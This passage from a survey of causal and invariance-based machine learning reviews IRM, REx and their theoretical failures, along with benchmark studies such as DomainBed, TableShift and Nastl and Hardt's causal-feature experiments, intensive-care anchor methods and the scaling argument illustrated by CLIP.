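The word "extrapolation" comes from another version, MM-REx, which minimises the worst weighted sum of the risks, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. Ordinary worst-case training allows no negative weights, so here it would choose the colour rule, whose worst error is 20%. But the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, is equivalent to eight parts of the second training environment minus seven parts of the first, since $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$. With weights as low as $-7$ allowed, the colour rule's worst error is 90% and the shape rule's is still 25%, so MM-REx would choose shape.

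V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the Colored MNIST test environment, close to IRM's 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues used the settings from the IRM experiment, so their figure has the same flaw as IRM's.

IRM and REx differ more when the mix of inputs changes. If only $P(X)$ differs between environments, the full set of inputs already satisfies IRM's condition, so there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM. REx still gives more weight to the environments where the model does badly. Krueger and colleagues tested this on versions of Colored MNIST in which, for example, some digits were more common in one training environment than in the other. They tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never beat guessing, and V-REx beat it in 2% to 24% of the settings, depending on the type of imbalance, which is too few to make it reliable.

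REx does worse when some environments are noisier than others. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and one hospital's monitors are less precise than another's but right on average. Even the best model will have a larger squared error at the first hospital. IRM can allow this difference, because the average blood pressure for given inputs is the same at both. REx instead pushes the model to predict worse at the second hospital, so that the errors match. In simulations with unequal noise, IRM succeeded and REx performed poorly.

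### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that in a linear setting, a predictor that is invariant across enough training environments is invariant across all environments, provided the training environments are sufficiently varied. The number of training environments required grows with the number of inputs, though they noted that two had often been enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

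Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for a simple model of classification. Each input is a mixture of stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and $d_e$ unstable ones. Given a label of $+1$ or $-1$, the features are normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label, and the means of the unstable features vary between environments. If the mixture is linear and the data are unlimited, then, apart from coincidences:

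- with more than $d_e$ training environments, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features;
- with $d_e$ or fewer, the solution to the IRM problem relies on unstable features.

The reason is that unstable features can be combined into something that looks stable. Suppose the greenness of a photograph has a signal of 2 in one country and 1 in another, while its brightness has a signal of 1 in the first and 2 in the second, both with noise of variance 1. Neither feature has a constant relation to the label, but their sum has a signal of 3 and noise of variance 2 in both countries, so the same classifier is best in both. A predictor that uses the sum along with the animal's shape satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower error than one that uses shape alone, so IRM selects it. In a third country where both associations reverse, the sum has a signal of $-3$.

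Training data from a third country, with signals of 2 and 2, would expose this combination, because the sum would be 4. But if the photographs have a third unstable feature, a new combination generally passes the test in all three countries. Each environment adds one equation and each unstable feature adds one unknown, so a solution generally exists as long as there are at least as many unknowns as equations.

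Colored MNIST is an easy case by this count, because it has two training environments and only one unstable feature. A collection of real photographs might have a handful of environments and hundreds of unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the stable predictor, if those features are informative enough. Their results extend to REx. In the example with two countries, the sum has the same error rate in both, so V-REx would not penalise it either.

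### A predictor that is stable only where it was trained

With a nonlinear network, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that behaves well only near the training data. They draw a ball around the centre of each training environment in the space of unstable features, making it large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only stable features inside these balls, but elsewhere it uses all the features, exactly as ERM would.

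The penalty depends only on training examples, and almost none of those lie outside the balls. The share that do is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 unstable features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is fewer than four examples in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of $p$, so in practice nobody could distinguish this predictor from the truly stable one by its training loss.

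In a new environment whose centre is far from those of all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves as ERM would. If the unstable associations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that training environments covering the whole range of possible ones would prevent this failure, but they argue that ERM should then do just as well.

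The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the IRMv1 loss barely penalises it, but not that training would find it. A network with such a strange rule may be hard to reach by small adjustments. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, so the network can in effect memorise each one.

Large networks do memorise, however, and memorisation can defeat the penalty in a simpler way. If a network reproduces every training label exactly, then $\Phi - Y$ is zero for every example in the simplified version above, so the gradient is zero in every environment, whatever features the network used.

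### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues answered the question that Arjovsky and colleagues had left open by finding a non-invariant predictor with zero penalty and a lower training loss than the invariant one. Their example has complete overlap between environments, unlimited data and only two clues.

It is the simplified Colored MNIST with different numbers. Shape is now right 90% of the time in every environment. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Shape is the better clue throughout, so this should be easier than the original problem. The table gives the loss, again half the squared error, for the solution to each training problem. For IRMv1, this is the limit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

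| Predictor | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Test: colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as first defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. Its output always has the sign that shape indicates, with a magnitude of 0.956 when shape and colour agree and 0.294 when they disagree. The correct values are 0.946 and 0.385 in the first environment and 0.929 and 0.5 in the second, so IRMv1's predictor is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. In each environment these two mistakes cancel in the gradient, so scaling all the outputs together would not help, and the penalty is zero. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would correct both mistakes, but differently in each environment, which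 is why the original IRM problem excludes this predictor.

Adding more environments does not solve the problem. For a given predictor, the gradient in this example has the form $F + \beta_e G$, where $\beta_e$ is the share of examples in which colour is wrong, and $F$ and $G$ depend only on the predictor. If the gradient is zero for two values of $\beta_e$, then $F$ and $G$ are both zero, and so is the gradient for every other value. Any further environments therefore exclude no predictors that the first two did not. Using a different range of $\beta_e$ can help. IRMv1 picks the invariant predictor if colour is wrong in 29% to 71% of training examples on average, because the other predictor then no longer has the lower training loss.

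All three trained predictors in the table choose labels by shape, so each is 90% accurate in the test environment. The failure is in how confident their predictions are, which matters when a hospital uses a predicted risk but not when it uses only a yes or no. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images coloured in these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM on test loss, rather than worse, but it no longer had the clear advantage it had shown on the original Colored MNIST.

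They identified two further problems. One is that IRMv1 is sensitive to chance variation. In an example with three training environments, the exact condition selects the shape rule. But if the reliability of shape and colour changes by half a percentage point or less, as it would under random sampling, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the condition. IRMv1 tolerates such noise when $\lambda$ is moderate, but as $\lambda$ grows it switches abruptly to the zero predictor. A developer therefore needs a value of $\lambda$ large enough to remove the shortcut but small enough to avoid the switch, and has no principled way to find it from the training environments.

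The other problem affects even the original formulation of IRM. When two predictors are both invariant, IRM picks the one with the lower training error, which may do worse in new environments. In the paper's example, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The other has a slightly lower loss in the training environments, but its loss can approach 0.50 in new ones.

### Repairs

Several researchers tried to add what the penalty lacked. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, observe that an invariant representation may include only some of the label's causes, and so fail when another cause changes. Their method trains a second representation to capture information specific to each environment, and requires the two representations to be independent among examples with the same label, as the label's causes and effects are in their causal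 graph. They prove that this condition and invariance together recover all the causes and nothing else. They report better accuracy than other methods in the worst environment and similar accuracy on average. The proof assumes that both conditions hold exactly in every environment the graph allows, whereas a penalty enforces them only approximately and on the training data.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another objective, MRI-v1, and compares it with IRMv1 on two versions of Colored MNIST. On one, the test risk was 0.73 for ERM, 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI-v1, close to the 0.24 of an ideal model. On the other, MRI-v1 scored 0.64 and IRMv1 0.69, while the ideal was 0.58. With a different optimisation procedure, IRMv1 scored 0.69 on both versions, in training and testing. That is the cross-entropy of a model that gives each label a probability of 50%, so IRMv1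 had apparently collapsed to the useless predictor that Kamath and colleagues describe.

Results like these show that a better objective can stop a model from relying on a known shortcut in an artificial dataset. They are weaker evidence about photographs or medical scans, where nobody can list the unstable features in advance. On four datasets from DomainBed, Krueger and colleagues found ERM, IRM and V-REx about equally accurate.

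Researchers have also applied the idea of shared optimality to other kinds of training, with similar problems. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study an objective that spreads out the full set of examples while keeping each class compact, so that different classes lie in perpendicular directions. They trained a network with this objective on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. The network recognised only 10.9% of the waterbirds photographed on land. They then added a requirement modelled on IRM, that the same coding operator be optimal in every training environment. They prove that a representation of the background alone can meet this requirement and come arbitrarily close to the best possible score, even when a perfectly reliable clue is available. That representation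 can still be wrong about almost every example when the association reverses.

This limit does not apply directly to IRM, whose condition concerns predictions. If the background predicts the label correctly 99% of the time in one training environment and 98% in another, the probability of the label given the background differs between them, so IRM would in principle reject the background as a predictor. But the difference is small, and IRM may not detect it from limited data.

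### What its inventors came to think

Arjovsky and colleagues had not expected IRM to help everywhere. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom argues that most image classification is a causal problem, because people label the picture after looking at it. Schölkopf and colleagues had taken the opposite view of digit recognition. If the students are right, $P(Y \mid X)$ is often stable already and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expected invariance to be more useful where the label comes from somewhere other than the image, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

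In December 2026, Lopez-Paz wrote that the empirical evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited", and cited the papers of Rosenfeld and Kamath and their colleagues among the reasons. His other explanations are that the two-level problem is so hard to solve that researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1, and that a label carries too few bits of information to determine which mechanism a model has learned. He now proposes to look for invariance in the longer answers of language models.

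## Do causal methods predict better in new environments?

Most large comparisons have found that causal methods do no better than ordinary training, which agrees with Lopez-Paz's verdict on IRM. A few newer studies report gains, and researchers have proposed several explanations for why the results differ.

### Early comparisons on images and tables

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, ran one of the first large tests. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. They trained each method on all but one environment, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each environment. They used the same kind of network for every method and tried the same number of settings for each.

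When the researchers chose settings using only held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy over the seven datasets, V-REx 65.6%, and IRM 65.4%. Nastl and Hardt summarize the study as finding that no method, causal or otherwise, systematically beat ordinary training.

Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023) built TableShift, a similar benchmark for tabular data, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as health, education and public policy. The results were much the same. Some robust methods had a smaller shift gap, the difference between out-of-distribution and held-out accuracy, but this was because their held-out accuracy was lower.

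These benchmarks test particular algorithms, so a defender of causal methods could reply that those algorithms failed to find the causes. Many of the datasets also fail the test of Salaudeen and colleagues, because their shifts do not break the associations that ordinary training relies on.

### Sixteen tasks with the features sorted by hand

Nastl and Hardt avoided the first problem by choosing the causal features themselves. The columns of a table often have plain meanings, such as age or education, so a person can judge which ones affect the target. To choose the features for 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, they consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

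They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. Arguably causal features include these and any that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the target almost certainly affects.

In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people who learn they have diabetes often change how they live. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are anti-causal. So is health insurance, because the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

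| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Each task had a natural change of environment. For example, the researchers tested income models on New England after training them on other parts of the United States, and tested unemployment models on people without a high school diploma. For every group of features, they trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by held-out accuracy. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

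Within the margins of error, models with all the features had the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, both on held-out data and in the new environment. In some tasks the difference may be due to chance, but the causal features did not do significantly better in any task. The arguably causal features likewise did at least as well as the causal ones in every task.

In seven tasks, the models with all features had a significantly better shift gap than the causal models, meaning they lost less accuracy when the environment changed. The causal features had a better shift gap only when predicting death in hospital, where the model gave every patient the more common label. In 15 tasks, the shift gaps of the arguably causal features were indistinguishable from those of all features.

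Adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks, even though the anti-causal features should have been the most dangerous. On their own, they did no better on held-out data than always predicting the more common label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. They may have helped because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. Features too weak to change any prediction by themselves can still change one that the other features leave close to 50%.

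### Algorithms that look for the causes

Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM, REx and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was usually between that of ordinary models trained on the causal features and those trained on the arguably causal ones. The methods may have found a similar set of stable features, or they may have been weak predictors.

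Algorithms that try to identify causes seldom returned any. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one in only one of the six tasks for which the researchers report its results. Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer causal arrows from patterns of statistical independence. PC returned causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. In the unemployment task, PC's output included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

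### What the result depends on

The causal models had few features, and in seven of the 16 tasks they mostly predicted the majority label. The clinic example shows how this can happen even when the causal feature matters. Even smokers have only a 20% chance of lung disease, so the most accurate rule based on smoking alone is to call everyone healthy. That rule is right for 89% of patients at the first clinic and 96.2% at the second. The best rule using both smoking and cough predicts disease only for smokers who cough, and is right for 95% and 97.4%.

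The example also shows why a shift gap can mislead. Calling everyone healthy is 7.2 percentage points more accurate at the second clinic than at the first, while the better rule gains only 2.4 points, even though it is more accurate at both clinics. Nastl and Hardt also checked their findings using balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, and reached the same conclusions.

They may have put some features in the wrong group, so they trained another 468,000 models to see how much this mattered. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random sets of features per task. Almost none of these feature sets predicted significantly better than the full set.

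The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student using tutoring software will answer a question correctly. Several sets of features predicted better in the new environment than the full set, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This does not favour causal models, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for the result. Perhaps how hard a skill is depends on what students have already been taught, so the causal relation holds only locally, as in Cartwright's example of class sizes.

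These checks cannot supply causes that nobody recorded, so the study tests the causes that a careful person could identify in an existing table rather than the complete set of parents in the minimax theorem. This limits the study as a test of the theory, though it still fairly tests what most developers could do with it.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) got similar results with the same feature groups in *When Shift Happens*. They trained five kinds of model on eight of the TableShift tasks and averaged the results over five random settings per method. The table gives accuracy in the new environments.

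| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which protects the worst-off group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Models using only the causal features were 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than models using all the features. The arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set for three of the five methods, so dropping features that have no plausible effect on the target may sometimes help. But these differences are at most 1.2 points, and boosted trees, the most accurate method, did best with all the features.

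### Nastl and Hardt's explanation

Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that data of this kind meet its assumptions. They conclude that proponents of causal methods should find real datasets on which the methods succeed. They name two candidates from earlier research: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of clinical information system.

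They also suggest a reason using all the features works so well. If one environment is a reweighted version of another, the most accurate possible classifier is the same in both. With enough data, ordinary training on a modest number of features often comes close to it.

This requires the weights to depend only on the inputs, and adding features can make that more likely. Cough alone gives the wrong risk at the second clinic. But that clinic differs from the first only in having fewer smokers, so once smoking is also an input, the best rule at the first clinic is also the best at the second. Including smoking, which a causal purist would accept as a feature, therefore makes it safer to use cough, which the purist would reject.

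The argument fails if the change affects the cough itself. Suppose flu makes every patient at the first clinic cough. The rule that uses both inputs now classifies every smoker as sick, and its accuracy drops from 95% to 59%. The accuracy of the rule that uses only smoking stays at 89%.

### Gains in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues report the largest positive result. Their data cover about 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. Earlier researchers had found that many domain generalisation methods did little better than simple baselines in intensive care.

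Six of the databases cover broadly similar patients. The researchers tested models on each of these after training on the other five. They then trained on all six and tested on three they had marked in advance as very different: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. The models predicted circulatory failure within eight hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours, as well as blood levels of lactate and creatinine, which help doctors detect these conditions.

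Anchor methods penalise errors that a whole database has in common. The strength of the penalty is set by $\gamma$, and a value of 1 gives ordinary training. For predicting creatinine, anchor boosting with $\gamma$ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four of the databases and 3% on the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, a score for how well the model detects rare events improved by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's hospital. The other cases showed no clear gain.

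To show what a 1% reduction in error is worth, the researchers estimated how many patients from the new database a model trained only on that database would need to match the anchor model. For anchor boosting on an older set of records from a Boston hospital, the best $\gamma$ roughly doubled that number. Linear anchor regression did the same on three other databases. By this measure, a small reduction in error can be worth as much as doubling a local dataset.

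The children's hospital had the largest reduction in error, but the reduction looks less impressive on this scale, because a model trained on fewer than 100 of the hospital's own patients could match any of the models trained elsewhere.

The method can achieve these gains when $\gamma$ is chosen well. A value chosen using the training databases tends to be too small for very different hospitals, so a hospital without labelled data of its own could not count on the full gain.

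It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the causal theory. The theory requires that nothing in the system affects the anchor, but the method still helped when the anchor was diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a patient's stay and which can therefore reflect what happened during it. This result makes the method easier to apply and suggests the penalty may help for reasons the theory does not cover.

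### How many local patients are enough?

The value of a method for new environments also depends on how soon the new environment supplies data. Londschien and colleagues gave their models records from increasing numbers of patients in the new database and found three regimes:

- With very few local patients, it is best to use the model from elsewhere as it is, and even to leave the local patients out of the choice of settings.
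- With more, it is best to adjust that model. For boosted trees, the researchers kept the questions that each tree asks and updated only the numbers at its leaves, which takes less data than growing new trees.
- With many, it is best to train on local patients alone, because the outside data no longer help.

For five of the six similar databases, the outside data were as useful as records from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once records from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as records from about 100 local patients. A method that improves prediction without local data therefore matters most to new or small hospitals, and less to those that can soon label thousands of their own cases.

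### Guided feature engineering on census data

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from using causal information to favor some columns of a table instead of excluding the others. The system builds new features from the columns, for example by multiplying two of them or taking the logarithm of one. It first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the columns into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and everything else. Three programs trained by trial and error then choose which groups to combine and how. The programs may use any column, but they earn a larger reward when they improve prediction by using direct causes.

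The researchers tested the features on US census data, using boosted trees to make the predictions. They compared the features with alternatives including the original columns and GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, first on held-out data and then in the new environment.

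| Task and change | Original columns | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

In the two tests that moved between states, CAFE scored slightly below the original columns before the move and 5 to 10 points above them after it. Causal theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of causal guidance. CAFE has both engineered features and causal guidance, which the original columns lack, and it differs from GRFG in more than the guidance. Malarkkan and colleagues also replaced the causal groups with groups based on correlation, which lowered the score by 8% on a wine-quality dataset and 3% on Boston house prices. But they ran that test on held-out data from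 the same environment. The census results also cover only three changes of environment and have no margins of error.

In two further tests, CAFE's lead over GRFG shrank or disappeared. On industrial data with a known causal structure, the lead was 4.3% with one of the target's causes deleted from the table and 1.2% with three deleted. When the target's own mechanism was altered, the lead survived small and moderate changes but disappeared after a large one.

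*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) also reports better out-of-distribution predictions on real tabular data. Its method searches for columns that give a low average error and a similar error in each environment. For images, *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) argues that a feature can be the same in every environment and still be useless for prediction. It scores parts of a learned representation by whether they are necessary and sufficient for the label, and reports consistent gains on several benchmarks.

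All of these positive results come from the methods' developers, who had more reason to tune their own methods well than to tune competing ones. DomainBed is stronger evidence in this respect, because it reports no improvement from a method its own authors had helped to invent.

The gains don't contradict Nastl and Hardt's main finding, because anchor regression and CAFE keep features that are not causes and only change how much the model relies on them. The evidence is clearly against discarding such features, and more mixed on using causal ideas to adjust their influence.

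### How strong the shift must be

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why invariant predictors often predict worse than ordinarily trained ones. The available environments may not be enough to identify which features are stable, and the stable features may predict poorly in the target environment.

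A small model shows both. The target $Y$ has two causes and two effects:

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_3 \leftarrow Y + \varepsilon_3, \qquad X_4 \leftarrow Y + \varepsilon_4$$

All the noise has variance 1. The new environment adds $t$ to $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, while $X_4$ responds to $Y$ as before. The sum $X_1 + X_2$ and the two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$, are equally noisy readings of $Y$ in training, so the best predictor there averages the three and has an error of $1/3$. In the new environment, $X_3$ is too high by $t$, which makes the average too high by $t/3$ and raises the error to $1/3 + t^2/9$.

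| Shift $t$ | All four features | Causes and $X_4$ | Both causes | $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 11 |

The predictor with only the two causes beats the one with all the features when $t$ exceeds about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. A developer who knew that $X_4$ was stable could keep it too, and the resulting predictor would need a shift of only about 1.2 to beat the one with all the features. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features predict best only after a strong shift. The natural shifts in their 16 tasks may have been too mild for causal features to have an advantage.

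The last column shows the risk of finding only some of the causes. Suppose the developer has two training environments that differ only in the average of $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction then returns only $X_1$, which is a true cause, but a model that uses it alone predicts worse whenever $X_2$ shifts and is the worst of the four throughout. IRM and V-REx don't help with these two environments either, because they learn the same predictor as ordinary training.

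### When other features stand in for a missing cause

Most tables lack some of the target's causes, and other columns can partly replace them. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, offer this as an explanation for results like Nastl and Hardt's. In their example the target has two causes, but the developer has recorded only $C_2$. The developer also has a proxy, $X$, which does not affect the target but depends on the hidden cause $C_1$:

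$$Y \leftarrow C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X \leftarrow C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. A causal model uses $C_2$ alone and has an error of 2, half of which comes from the hidden cause $C_1$. Adding $C_2$ to $X$ gives $C_1 + \varepsilon_X$, a noisy measurement of $C_1$, and a model that also uses this sum has an error of 1.5. If both models keep their original weights, their errors in new environments are as follows.

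| Change | $C_2$ alone | $C_2$ and the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The recorded cause varies more | 2 | 1.5 |
| The hidden cause rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| The proxy gains noise of variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The proxy reads 2 too high | 2 | 2.5 |

The causal model is more fragile when the hidden cause changes, because its inputs don't reflect the change. Using the proxy does harm only when something disturbs the proxy itself. A model of patient risk could face either problem. A laboratory value may show that patients at a new hospital are sicker in a way no other column records, or the hospital may just measure the value differently.

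This account fits Nastl and Hardt's study well. Their strict definition of a causal feature left as few as four or five features in many tasks, so there were many missing causes for which the other columns could serve as proxies. It would also explain why even anti-causal features helped.

### Hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues give a related explanation. If a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the target, and its distribution differs between environments, then neither $P(Y \mid X)$ nor $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. An algorithm that searches for one stable relation therefore cannot find one.

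Suppose a drug speeds up recovery, and one hospital has sicker patients and gives higher doses. Within each hospital, patients on higher doses recover faster than similar patients on lower ones. In the pooled data, higher doses go with slower recovery because they mostly went to the sicker group. In a simulation with this structure, ordinary regression learned the wrong direction for the effect, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the average and spread, to the model recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved the predictions further.

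On this view, a model for several environments should learn how the relation differs between them, and extra columns help because they carry information about the confounder. The idea is plausible for many of the tabular tasks. For example, state policies affect both household income and whether someone receives food stamps.

The evidence that confounding explains the benchmark results is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the relation between inputs and target varies across environments, using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a yes-or-no target the measure cannot exceed one bit, but their estimates for seven of the eight tasks lie between 1.88 and 2.13, so they must be wrong. The other shifts they measured could have arisen without any hidden confounder. They asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders in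 particular datasets.

Reddy et al. and Zuo and Wang both accept that using all the features usually works better, but they don't think this makes causal structure irrelevant. In both accounts, causal structure determines when the extra features help.

### Choosing a method without labels from the new environment

Even if a causal method would predict better in a new environment, a developer who chooses between models by held-out accuracy may not select it.

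DomainBed shows how much the method of choosing settings matters on Colored MNIST, where IRM had its best-known success. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training environments, IRM averaged 52.0% accuracy over three choices of test environment, and ordinary training averaged 51.5%. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM averaged 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. Some settings let IRM avoid the shortcut, but a developer could not identify them from the training environments.

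A few labels from the new environment can be enough to choose the better predictor if the candidates differ enough. Kostin and colleagues prove that for linear models, choosing the better of two predictors takes a number of labels proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors in the new environment. No procedure can reliably do it with fewer. In their example with two causes and two effects, the errors of the predictor that uses all the variables and the one that drops $X_3$ differ by 0.83 at a shift of 3 but by only 0.02 at a shift of 1.3, so choosing between them at the smaller shift takes about 40 times as many labels. A wrong choice at that shift also matters far less, because it adds only 0.02 to the error.

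The procedure trains a model on half of the new labels and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. It then uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates and drops any that differ too much from the combination. With plenty of data from the old environment and enough new labels, the result is guaranteed not to be much worse than training on the new labels alone. The minimum number of new labels grows with the number of features. When these conditions hold, a developer can include causal predictors among the candidates with little risk.

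Zuo and Wang try to adapt to a new environment without labels from it. Their method learns from the training environments when a proxy is reliable, using statistics such as its variance and its correlation with the recorded causes. It then computes the same statistics from unlabelled data in the new environment and decides whether to use the proxy. This improved predictions in simulations and in two applications, although the gains on census income were small. The method can work only if some of the training environments disturbed the proxy.

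Unlabelled data are sometimes not enough to decide whether to drop the proxy. In the last table, the proxy's average rises by 2 both when the hidden cause rises by 2 and when the proxy reads 2 too high. The recorded cause looks the same as before in both cases, so the unlabelled data are identical. Dropping the proxy would raise the error from 2.5 to 6 in the first case and lower it from 2.5 to 2 in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires labels or outside knowledge of what has changed.

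## Do very large training sets make causal methods unnecessary?

Researchers designed most of the causal methods described so far for models that learn from a few environments, such as two clinics or six hospital databases. Large image and language models learn from hundreds of millions of web pages and photographs from a huge variety of settings. If this training data covers nearly every kind of input the model will receive in use, little distribution shift remains for causal methods to address.

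### The argument from scale

Lopez-Paz treats what he calls the "scaling hypothesis" as the main objection to his own view. According to this hypothesis, a model with enough data would see every correlation in every environment, so nobody would need a separate principle for finding the stable ones. Salaudeen, quoted by Stanford HAI, says researchers in domain generalisation tend to assume something similar.

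Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly in 90% of the photographs in every collection. In one collection the background identifies it correctly 95% of the time, so ordinary training favours the background. If we add nine collections of the same size in which the background is correct only half the time, it is correct in 54.5% of all the photographs, and ordinary training favours shape. This change requires neither a causal graph nor a record of which collection each photograph came from.

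A large model may still be able to use an unstable clue, such as the background of a photograph. If the photograph contains signs of its location, the model can learn to rely on the background in some places and ignore it in others. A method that keeps only invariant relations would discard that information.

Language models have a further advantage because their training text includes what people have written about causes. Judea Pearl had argued that no system could answer causal questions from observational data alone. In a 2023 interview that Lopez-Paz quotes, Pearl said he had not considered that the training text might contain causal information, which a program can cite. A model trained on medical textbooks, for example, does not have to infer from patient records whether disease causes cough.

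### Why CLIP was more robust

The best-known evidence for the scaling argument comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training gives an image and its own caption similar numerical representations, and mismatched pairs different ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest match. It can therefore be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot use.

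Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on the replicated test set of Recht and colleagues, while CLIP models lose about 6, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measure this advantage as effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

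Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on new data expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. For example, if ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the new data, $\beta$ is 63% for any model that scores 75% on ImageNet. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new data then has an effective robustness of 6 points, and on a plot of the two accuracies it lies above the line that the ordinary models follow.

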